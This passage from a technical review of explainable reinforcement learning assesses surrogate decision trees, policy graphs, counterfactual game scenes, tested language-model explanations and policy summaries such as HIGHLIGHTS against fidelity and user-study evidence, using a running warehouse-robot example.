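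Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the surrogate learns the whole policy from 36 states. These are probably not the critical states, because an agent on the border between two actions has little preference for either, and choosing the wrong one should do little harm. The warehouse robot's border states would more likely come from the open corridor, where left and straight are almost equally good, than from the narrow door.

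Agreement with the policy was a poor guide to how well the surrogates played. A logistic regression that imitated a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man agreed with it in 82.9 percent of states but scored badly. In the racing game RoadRunner, a tree agreed with a deep Q-network (DQN) in only 54.7 percent of states but scored higher than the network.

In a later paper, *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the border states and fitted the surrogates to every state the agent visited in 1,000 episodes. The table shows the surrogates' returns as a percentage of the agent's own. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft softly between two flags.

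| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the actions' index numbers as quantities. It calculates a single number, such as 6.76, and rounds it to get action 7. If the agent sometimes takes action 3 and sometimes action 9 in similar states, the regression may predict action 6, which could be unrelated to either.

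In the last row, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0 percent of states and the logistic regression in 73.0 percent, but the tree earned less than half of the agent's return, while the regression earned 198.4 percent of it. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network with a simpler controller. For an explanation, such a high return is a warning, because the regression must behave differently from the agent to do so much better. A developer could not rely on it to find out why the agent lands badly.

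High agreement can also be trivial. A tree with a single leaf perfectly imitates an agent that takes the same action in every state it visits. Two Atari agents trained with A2C did this, and the table leaves them out.

### Weighting errors by what they cost

Suppose a test uses 1,000 states, of which 20 are at narrow doors and 980 are in open corridors. A surrogate that errs at all 20 doors and nowhere else agrees with the robot 98 percent of the time, but it is wrong in every critical state. Another surrogate that errs in 20 corridor states also scores 98 percent. Going straight instead of left loses 10 points at a door and 0.2 in a corridor, so the first surrogate's errors lose 200 points in total and the second's lose 4.

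A cost-weighted score shows this difference by averaging the following quantity over all states:

cost(s) = | Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, surrogate's action) |.

This also distinguishes between errors within a single state. Beside the ledge, a surrogate that goes straight is off by 0.2 points, while one that turns right is off by 19. The absolute value matters when the agent chooses the worse action. If the robot turns right at the ledge and the surrogate goes left, the surrogate's action is better, but it still misrepresents the robot by 19 points.

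The VIPER algorithm uses costs of this kind to train decision trees. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, point out that in some critical states, failing to take the agent's action forfeits all later reward. The cost of one error can then grow with the length of the episode. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Let the current policy act and record the states it reaches. The agent acts in the first round and the latest tree in later ones.
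2. Label every state with the action the agent would take there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the collection, in which states with a higher weight appear more often.
4. Train a tree on the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. As *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, sets out, the weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

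where V(s) is the return the agent expects from that state. If the agent always takes the action it rates best, this is the best-minus-worst measure of criticality. It equals 0.4 in the corridor and 10 at the door. The 20 door states make up 2 percent of the collection but about 34 percent of the weighted sample, so a tree that ignores them no longer looks accurate in training.

Letting the tree act can also teach it to recover from small mistakes. A mistake may lead to a state that the agent never visits, and the agent's label then shows the tree what to do there. ReShap's surrogates learn only from states the agent visited, so their training lacks these examples.

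The weights come from the network's outputs, so VIPER gives very little weight to a ledge that the network fails to detect. Training then does little to make the tree reproduce the robot's fatal right turn. The tree may go left, as it does at other ledges, in which case a developer who reads it will not find the fault. For agents that output action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of the probabilities as Q-values, so the problem of overconfident policies also applies.

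### Whether anyone can read the tree

A surrogate explains a policy only if people can follow it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of DAGGER, an older method that ignores Q-values, but still larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER optimises the tree without regard to readability. One can always list the rules that led to an action, but if the tree is deep, nobody could work through them unaided.

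ReShap has a version of this problem. Qian and colleagues print the trees with only three levels to make them legible, but the returns and agreement scores belong to the full trees, which are different policies from the ones printed. The Atari trees also test the 16 numbers from the image network, which have no known meaning. A reader can't tell from a rule such as "if feature 13 is above 0.81" whether the agent is reacting to a ghost. The LunarLander trees are easier to interpret because they use physical quantities, such as the speed of descent.

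Both papers tested the trees on people, with 30 participants in the earlier study and 50 in the later one. Participants received a tree and the feature values for four Ms. Pac-Man states, and had to work out which action the tree would give. This measures whether people can follow a tree, and someone could answer all four questions correctly even if the tree had nothing to do with the agent. The later study's questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. These values fit the earlier paper's tree, but ReShap's own tree starts with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81, so we probably can't learn anything about ReShap from the answers.

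### Letting the explanation act

A policy graph is another kind of surrogate. Its nodes are simplified descriptions of states, and its connections record how often the agent took each action and which state followed. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao built such graphs for CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. They described each state with statements such as "the pole is falling to the left" and "the cart is near the middle". They could then use the graph to answer questions such as "What will you do in this state?" and "Why didn't you move right?"

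Earlier researchers had checked such answers by comparing them with sentences written by experts. Climent and colleagues instead used the graph to control the cart, choosing the action the agent had taken most often under the same description. The pole often fell, which revealed a gap that judging the sentences alone had not. They concluded that the agent had learned that a leaning pole can be stable because the cart is moving, which the ten original statements couldn't express. After they added two statements for this case, the graph balanced the pole about as often as the agents did.

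They repeated the test with 105 agents at different stages of training. A run counted as a success if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

| Who chose the actions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Agent | 78.65% |
| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Agent or graph, at random each step | 72.95% |
| Agent or random action, at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions | 0.00% |

The mixed policies test whether the graph's choices are compatible with the agent's. Random actions in half of the steps ruined nearly every run, whereas the graph's actions did little harm. But the agent had a chance to correct the graph's errors at the next step. An agent can straighten a leaning pole this way, but it can't recover a robot that has gone over a ledge.

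The agent and the graph differed considerably despite their nearly equal success rates. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graph did better than the agent it was supposed to describe. On the same runs, the correlation between how far each moved the cart was only 0.26. The graph also tended to fail early, between about steps 25 and 50, which Climent and colleagues attribute to situations where the pole is far from upright. Those are the critical states of CartPole, since a pole that leans that far leaves little room for a wrong move. They conclude that the graph describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain every run.

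A more direct test would give the surrogate control only in critical states. Researchers could adapt the procedure for measuring true criticality by replacing its random actions with a single action chosen by the surrogate.

### How programs generate counterfactual states

A counterfactual state concerns one decision, so it doesn't have to represent the whole policy as a surrogate does. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill. She might be avoiding a ghost, or the agent might not have found the shortest path. If the agent takes the direct path in an otherwise identical scene without the ghost, the ghost explains the detour.

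Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed a method that draws such scenes for Atari agents:

1. An encoder network compresses the game image to 16 numbers. A rival network tries to predict the agent's action from them, and the encoder learns to prevent this, so the numbers keep mainly what is irrelevant to the action.
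2. A generator network learns to redraw the image from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to infer the missing details from the probabilities.
3. To explain a decision, the program searches the agent's internal representation for a nearby point where the agent would prefer another action, and calculates the action probabilities there.
4. The generator draws a new image from the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

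The third step finds an internal state that leads to the new action, but the method does not guarantee that the agent would enter that state if given the image drawn in the fourth step.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, proposed a simpler approach. They sort recorded game images by the action the agent took, then train a generator to translate images from one action to another, much like turning photographs of horses into zebras. Given an image and a desired action, the generator must produce a new image that looks real and that a second network, trained to recognise the agent's actions, assigns to the desired action. Translating the new image back must also restore the original, which discourages needless changes. The method needs only recorded images and actions, not access to the agent's network.

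Agents repeat the same few routes, so Huber and colleagues made theirs act randomly in a fifth of the steps to record more varied states. They also removed duplicates and used the same number of images for each action. Without these precautions, the share of generated scenes that produced the intended action fell from 59 to 45 percent for one agent.

### Does the action change, and is the scene possible?

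Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on three main measures. Validity is the share of altered scenes in which the agent takes the intended action. Proximity measures how little the pixel values change in total, and sparsity is the share of pixel values that don't change.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson's method |
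|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, seeks blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, seeks power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, avoids ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

Validity is the fidelity test for a counterfactual state. A scene that fails it misrepresents what the agent would do, and even the better method's scenes failed 30 to 54 percent of the time. Some of these failures may come from how Huber and colleagues ran the test. The agents normally receive four consecutive frames, from which they can detect motion, but the method generates only one, so the agent was shown four copies of it with no motion between them. Running the agent on an image takes very little time, so a program for real use could test every scene and discard those that fail.

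Proximity was between 0.992 and 0.998 for all agents and both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of an Atari image is background, and erasing a ghost changes few pixels, although it changes the situation completely. In the warehouse, a person stepping into the aisle could likewise change only a small part of the image.

None of these measures shows whether the altered scene could occur. Olson and colleagues warn that an agent can choose the intended action with high probability even when any person would recognise the image as fake. They asked 30 people to rate 30 Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real images averaged 4.97, the method's images 4.00, and images from a reduced version of the method 1.93. The difference between the real images and the method's images was not statistically significant, but with only 30 participants that is weak evidence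 that they look equally real. A convincing image can also break the rules of the game, as in one generated scene from the submarine game Seaquest where the player had two submarines, which never happens.

For a critical state, the choice of alternative action matters for altered scenes as it does for saliency maps. At the ledge, the supervisor needs to see a scene in which the robot would turn right, especially one where the drop is still there. Olson and colleagues picked the alternative that required the largest change in the agent's internal representation. In their Ms. Pac-Man experiment with people, Huber and colleagues chose turning around if Ms. Pac-Man was in a corridor and a random new direction if she was at an intersection. Neither rule considers how much worse the outcome of the alternative action would be.

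### What people learned from altered scenes

Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states help people find a faulty agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one was faulty. They then examined ten scenes from each agent, with explanations, saw a summary of their own notes, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the scenes by the policy's entropy, one measure of criticality.

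Half of the participants saw generated scenes, and the other half saw real frames. The real frames were the closest ones, out of 25 million recorded, in which the agent had acted differently. Correct answers rose from 17 to 27 out of 30 with generated scenes, but fell from 19 to 14 with real frames. Both groups had a second attempt and a summary of their notes, so practice alone can't explain the improvement. After seeing the generated scenes, 60 percent of participants also identified the fault itself, which none of them had done from the videos.

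The real frames always showed possible scenes, but they often differed from the original in many ways. In one example for the faulty agent, the ship had moved, which hid the fault. The generated scenes differed less from the original, and the faulty agent's ship never moved in them, which participants could notice.

These scenes helped people even though Huber and colleagues later found that fewer than one in five produced the intended action. Participants only needed to know which object the agent ignored, and they could work that out because the ship stayed put while other things changed. The same scenes would have misled anyone who took them as literal predictions. Olson and colleagues also set one training setting for the faulty agent to twice the value they used for most agents, to make the changes in its scenes easier to see. Someone inspecting an unknown agent would not know that the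 setting needed changing.

Huber and colleagues set a harder task. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one sought blue ghosts, one sought power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five important states per agent, selected by the HIGHLIGHTS-Div algorithm, and had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. A slider under each state gradually turned it into the altered scene.

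Participants who saw no counterfactual states identified 0.8 of the three strategies on average, compared with 1.18 for those who saw states from Olson's method and 1.65 for those who saw states from GANterfactual-RL. GANterfactual-RL's advantage over both other conditions was statistically significant, but exclusions may have inflated it somewhat. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at the counterfactual states, answered nonsensically or rushed. This left all 30 people in the group without counterfactual states but only 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group, who may have been more diligent on average.

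Understanding the strategies did not help participants choose between agents. All three groups did about equally well when asked which of two agents should play for them to score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Participants were not more satisfied with the explanations either, and some complained about visual errors in the altered scenes.

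### Explanations that sound right

Written explanations avoid the visual errors, but a network can learn to write convincing ones without learning anything about the agent. Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves aloud while they played Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road, and then trained a network to produce similar sentences for an agent's moves. This training rewards resemblance to what a person would say, so the network can give a highly plausible reason that is wrong. For example, a person keeps left at a ledge to avoid the drop, and a network trained this way would give the same reason for a robot that is actually following the tape.

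In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) developed a benchmark meant to detect such errors. It uses Crafter, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents, called Diamond Seeker, Item Hoarder and Pacifist. Knowing the game is not enough to explain these agents, because two of them may take the same action in the same state for different reasons.

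The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent acts as it does, eleven what it would do if something were different, ten when it would take some other action, and ten what it plans to do. A language model writes an answer, and the benchmark scores it as follows:

1. A second language model, the evaluator, reads the state, the question and the explanation.
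2. It derives five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state, and the action the agent should take after that change if the claim is right.
3. The benchmark makes each change in the game and runs the agent.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match the agent's real actions.

The evaluator could misread an explanation, but it doesn't decide whether a prediction is correct, since this depends only on what the agent does.

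Kim and colleagues also propose FAX, a method for writing better explanations. A language model drafts an answer using tools such as Shapley values and splits the draft into separate claims. It then runs up to three tests on the agent for each doubtful claim. If the draft says that the agent made a pickaxe to collect iron, the model can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the agent still makes a pickaxe. It deletes or rewrites the claims that fail.

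| Method | Share of correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no claim tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, told to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The informativeness and fluency scores, which a language model assigned, are almost the same for explanations with very different shares of correct predictions, so they do not indicate fidelity. Asking the model to reconsider its draft had no measurable effect. Testing the claims more than doubled the score but used about 38,700 tokens per question instead of 14,900.

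However, FAX has an advantage in this benchmark because FAX and the benchmark both change the state and observe what the agent does. An explanation that reports the result of such a test leads the evaluator to predict that result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a model that makes the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims. That comparison would show whether the benefit comes from checking claims or just from having more observations of the agent.

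Each explanation is tested on different predictions, because the evaluator derives them from the explanation itself. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes the agent's whole strategy. The score of 0.46 is therefore suitable for comparing methods, but it does not mean that 46 percent of the statements are true. No people took part in the evaluation, so it is unknown whether FAX's explanations help people predict the agent's behavior.

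Kim and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers show how general knowledge can be mistaken for fidelity. On three familiar datasets, including one on diabetes and one on reoffending, a language model without tools scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. FAX scored 0.70. The language model could predict the classifiers' behaviour because the classifiers had learned what anyone would expect, such as that high glucose indicates diabetes. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. The score of the model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54 on the reoffending data, while FAX's average over the three datasets hardly changed.

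The robot that follows the tape would pass and fail in the same way. As long as every ledge has tape, "it keeps left because the floor ends" predicts its behaviour perfectly. Tests chosen based on the explanation may never expose the error, since it gives an evaluator no reason to think of tape. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states, used for every explanation. For this robot, the set would need scenes with tape but no drop, or a drop but no tape, and whoever compiles it would have to suspect the tape beforehand.

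## Do explanations help people predict what an agent will do and what it is after?

FAX more than doubled the share of correct predictions, but a language model made those predictions. To test whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to give them the explanation and a task, which they seldom do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed.

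Many studies with human participants only ask them how well they understood an explanation or how satisfied they were with it. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that such answers record opinions, and argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation.

### Tasks with a right answer

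Gyevnar and Towers describe tasks for debugging an agent (the first four in the table below) and for working alongside one (the next two). Time can be a measure in both cases. The questions about the warehouse robot are this report's own examples.

| Task | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the robot go left, straight or right? | Easy to check in any environment | Can be easy to guess, and one action explains little of a long run |
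| Goal | Does it want fast deliveries or no falls? | Easy to measure | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the door or the charger? | Explains more of a long run | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Change of action | What would make it go straight? | Easy to check in any environment | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |
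| Task score | How many parcels do robot and packer deliver together? | Usually easy to measure | A team can do well without an explanation |
| Conflict | How often do they block each other? | A practical problem in real workplaces | Difficult to measure |
| Time | How long does the person take? | Easy to measure | Very noisy |

The choice of task also limits which explanations researchers can test, because some explanations contain the answer. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without an explanation, or one that only states the agent's next action, to show how well people can guess. This is especially important in critical states. Almost anyone would predict that a working robot won't drive off a ledge, so people may score well there even if the explanation doesn't help them.

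### Four agents with different goals

Towers and colleagues used the goal task because an agent learns to maximise its total reward over an episode, and a single action may reveal little about that aim. They trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent earned a reward for each dot it ate, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for each step it stayed alive. The fourth lost reward for each step, so it learned to die quickly.

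They recruited 100 people online. In each question, participants saw a scene from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose that agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The explanations were:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during its training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
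- a sentence that stated the agent's next action;
- a SARFA saliency map, which highlights the features that most influence that action.

After each set of questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well they understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
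| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25 percent on average. With 400 answers, it would usually give between about 21 and 29 percent, so the last two results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

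The reward forecast did better mainly because of one agent. In 50.5 percent of cases, participants recognised the agent that was trying to die, but they were close to chance for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the forecast was enough to identify it.

When told the agent's next action, participants also did well on one goal, survival, with 46.5 percent correct, partly because they favored that answer. They answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, although it was correct only 100 times.

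With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. In 37 of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to die, people said its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map can convey a goal only if the network relies on the same features that people think matter for that goal. Otherwise, people will read their own reasons into the highlights.

The videos clearly helped the most, but participants still chose the wrong goal in almost half of cases. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 percent of the time but the one that ate dots only 40.5 percent, often mistaking it for the hunter.

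It isn't clear why the videos worked. They show a stretch of the agent's behaviour, whereas a saliency map or a statement of the next action covers a single decision. No group watched an ordinary video of the same agent, so the benefit may have come from watching the agent play for a while, whether or not the situation was similar.

The lead author also developed the two most successful methods. Others can check the figures against the published data, but the task suits methods that look ahead. SARFA, which explains why an agent prefers one action, might do better on a question about that action.

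The researchers took the 20 scenes from the four agents' games, five from each, without selecting for critical states. This could have affected the results in either direction. In an empty corridor of the maze, all four agents might turn the same way, so the next action would reveal nothing about the goal. Beside a ghost, the agent whose goal is to die should behave quite differently from the others, but the three that benefit from staying alive might all flee, and people could not tell them apart by that action.

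### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' ratings did not reliably reflect how much an explanation had helped them. They rated their understanding almost equally high for the statement of the next action (3.50) and the video (3.56), although they chose the right goal about half as often with the statement. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, but their accuracy with it was the second highest.

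Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With SARFA, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and only 23.9 percent of those were correct. With the statement of the next action, 20.8 percent of the 48 most confident answers were correct. Confidence seemed to be a sign of accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones.

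People's confidence reflected their accuracy when an explanation helped them, but they didn't notice when an explanation was useless to them. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the main questions included no attention checks. Both problems could have lowered accuracy, but they would hardly explain why people felt so sure of answers that were no better than guesses.

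### Earlier experiments with strategy games

Older experiments mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) report the largest of those considered here in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and, at each of 14 decision points, must attack an object in one of four quadrants of the map. None of the 124 participants had taken a course in AI. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and the last saw neither.

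Reward bars split each Q-value by type of reward. For every quadrant, they showed how many points the agent expected from damaging enemy forts, destroying them, damaging friendly forts and so on. At each decision point, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and the explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Reward bars had a clear effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't, while the effect of saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

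The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, though it seemed never to attack a friend by choice. It had learned to predict these penalties in training, when it sometimes attacked at random. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

The predictions showed no such overall benefit, and no group improved over time. At two decision points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. At four others, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to help. At three, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Anderson and colleagues think that people with both had too much information to process.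 Having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and that group ran out of time 17 times, out of 27 across all groups.

This suggests that someone can describe an agent's general approach well and still fail to predict its next move. It also shows that an average can be misleading. Anderson and colleagues warn that effects at different decision points cancel out when researchers combine them.

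In an earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps that highlighted whole objects were also no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do.

Causal explanations have done better. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) drew a graph of cause and effect in a simplified version of StarCraft II. For example, supply depots make a larger army possible, and the army destroys enemy units. A program then learned the strength of each connection from the agent's games. When someone asked why the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program generated the answer that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

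The study had 120 participants, split equally among four groups. All of them watched five clips, and all but the group without explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions about the agent's actions. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum score was 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
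| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Names the variable that the action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People made significantly better predictions with causal explanations than with no explanation or with one that named a variable. Assuming "I don't know" earned no points, the scores correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with no explanation. Adding detail didn't help, and scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from scores with no explanation.

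Participants' ratings reflected only part of this improvement. They rated causal explanations significantly higher for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction than explanations that named a variable. Compared with no explanation, causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in ratings of understanding or trust in the agent.

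However, the causal graph describes the game as well as the agent. Most participants had little experience with StarCraft II, and learning that depots support an army may help them predict any sensible player. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between participants' experience and their scores, which is some evidence against this concern. A stronger test would give one group the same graph as a lesson about the game, without connecting it to the agent's decisions.

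*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) is a recent successor to this approach that learns the causal graph from recorded games instead of relying on one drawn by hand. Eight experienced strategy game players predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. They got eight of eight predictions right with the graph and four of eight without it. The conditions differed in more than the graph, because people without it saw Shapley values and could look back at earlier states, while people with it could not look back. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and a difference of four answers is too small to support a stronger claim.

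### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses important states

All these experiments explained decisions that the researchers had selected. A policy summary instead shows a person a small selection of the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm chooses what to include. Amir and Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 2018. As Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe it, the original version worked as follows:

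1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and calculate the importance of every state it meets, which is the best Q-value minus the worst.
2. Keep the five most important states found so far. When a more important one appears, it replaces the least important of the five.
3. For each of these states, save a clip of 40 steps, including ten steps after the state itself.
4. After saving a clip, wait at least 50 steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

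For the warehouse robot, a ledge has an importance of 19 and a narrow door only 10, so all five clips could show ledges. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this repetition by comparing a new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. It would then compare another ledge with the ledge already shown, so the door could stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with 40 people in one experiment and 48 in another. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the better player. They chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly selected clips or clips from the beginning of the game. They did better still with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, mainly when comparing the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. The algorithm is still a standard baseline, for example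 in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025).

Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep Q-networks and changed the measure of a state's importance to the best Q-value minus the second-best. Their agents had nine actions, some with nearly the same effect, such as "left" and "up-left". The agents hardly ever used some actions, so the Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low, and the worst Q-value carried little information.

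This change would also make the warehouse robot's summary show the door and leave out the ledge, where the two best actions are almost equally good. The new measure can also understate a state's importance when actions overlap. If two commands both take the robot safely through the door, their Q-values should be almost equal, and the door would seem unimportant too.

### Important states or saliency maps?

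Huber and colleagues then tested whether people benefit more from seeing important states or from seeing what influenced the network. Their 133 participants watched summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The clips showed either random moments or important ones chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without overlaid saliency maps. Participants selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They also chose the agent they thought played better in each pair.

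| Summary | Chose the better player | Score for selecting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random moments, saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important states | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important states, saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

With clips from random moments, participants chose the better player barely more often than chance. Clips of important states raised this to 70 percent, a significant improvement. When both summaries had saliency maps, the difference was not significant. Participants did significantly better at selecting objects when they saw important states, whether or not the summaries had maps.

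Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either score. The maps may have helped a little with the written descriptions, whose average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 when the researchers added maps to the important states (p = 0.088). Participants who saw the maps were more likely to mention that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, while those who saw important states were better at identifying the agent's goal.

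The maps were also easy to misinterpret. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if the highlights were spread across the screen, because it seemed to take more information into account, but that agent had not yet learned which information was important. Huber and colleagues also found that their maps barely distinguished between actions, so a better saliency method might have helped more.

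Unlike in the experiment on four goals, ratings and performance agreed here. Participants who saw important states analysed strategies better and were also more satisfied with what they saw. Satisfaction can therefore accompany real understanding, but researchers need to measure both to know whether it does.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, the technique behind the reward bars. They ranked several reward functions, from one that leads to sensible play by human standards to one that leads to irrational play. Participants then chose the better of two agents trained on different reward functions. This resembles identifying goals, except that people can choose the better agent without being able to say what either agent's goal is.

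Towers and colleagues cite this experiment and the one on GANterfactual-RL as further evidence that people do poorly while feeling confident. That doesn't describe the GANterfactual-RL experiment very well, because its altered scenes helped people identify strategies but didn't make people more satisfied. Together, the two experiments seem to show that ratings are unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that people are always overconfident.

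### What people may wrongly infer from a summary

A person who sees only critical states has to guess how the agent behaves the rest of the time. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that agents of very different overall ability can have HIGHLIGHTS summaries that look alike if they act similarly in important states.

Suppose two warehouse robots handle ledges and doors equally well, but one delivers its parcel in 20 steps while the other wanders and takes 60. With a delivery reward of 12 points and a discount factor of 0.98, the first delivery is worth about 8.0 points (12 × 0.98²⁰) and the second about 3.6 (12 × 0.98⁶⁰). The second is worth less than half as much because of small mistakes in corridors. None of these mistakes would appear in a summary of critical states, so a viewer would probably conclude that the robots are equally good.

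The viewer could also misjudge how often the robot is in danger. Five clips of ledges might come from five risky moments in 50 runs or from a robot that spends most of its time near the edge. The viewer can't tell which from the clips alone, so a summary should at least state how common risky moments are.

Viewers can make a more serious error when the network fails to detect a danger. HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so the summary leaves out a ledge that the network mistakes for an open corridor. A viewer who sees the robot avoid every ledge it detects may conclude that it avoids all ledges.

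People also differ in how they extend what they have seen to new situations. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) examines whether people expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar states, or instead infer its goal and work out the best action from that. The researchers made a summary for each way of thinking and asked people to predict the agent's actions in states the summary had left out.

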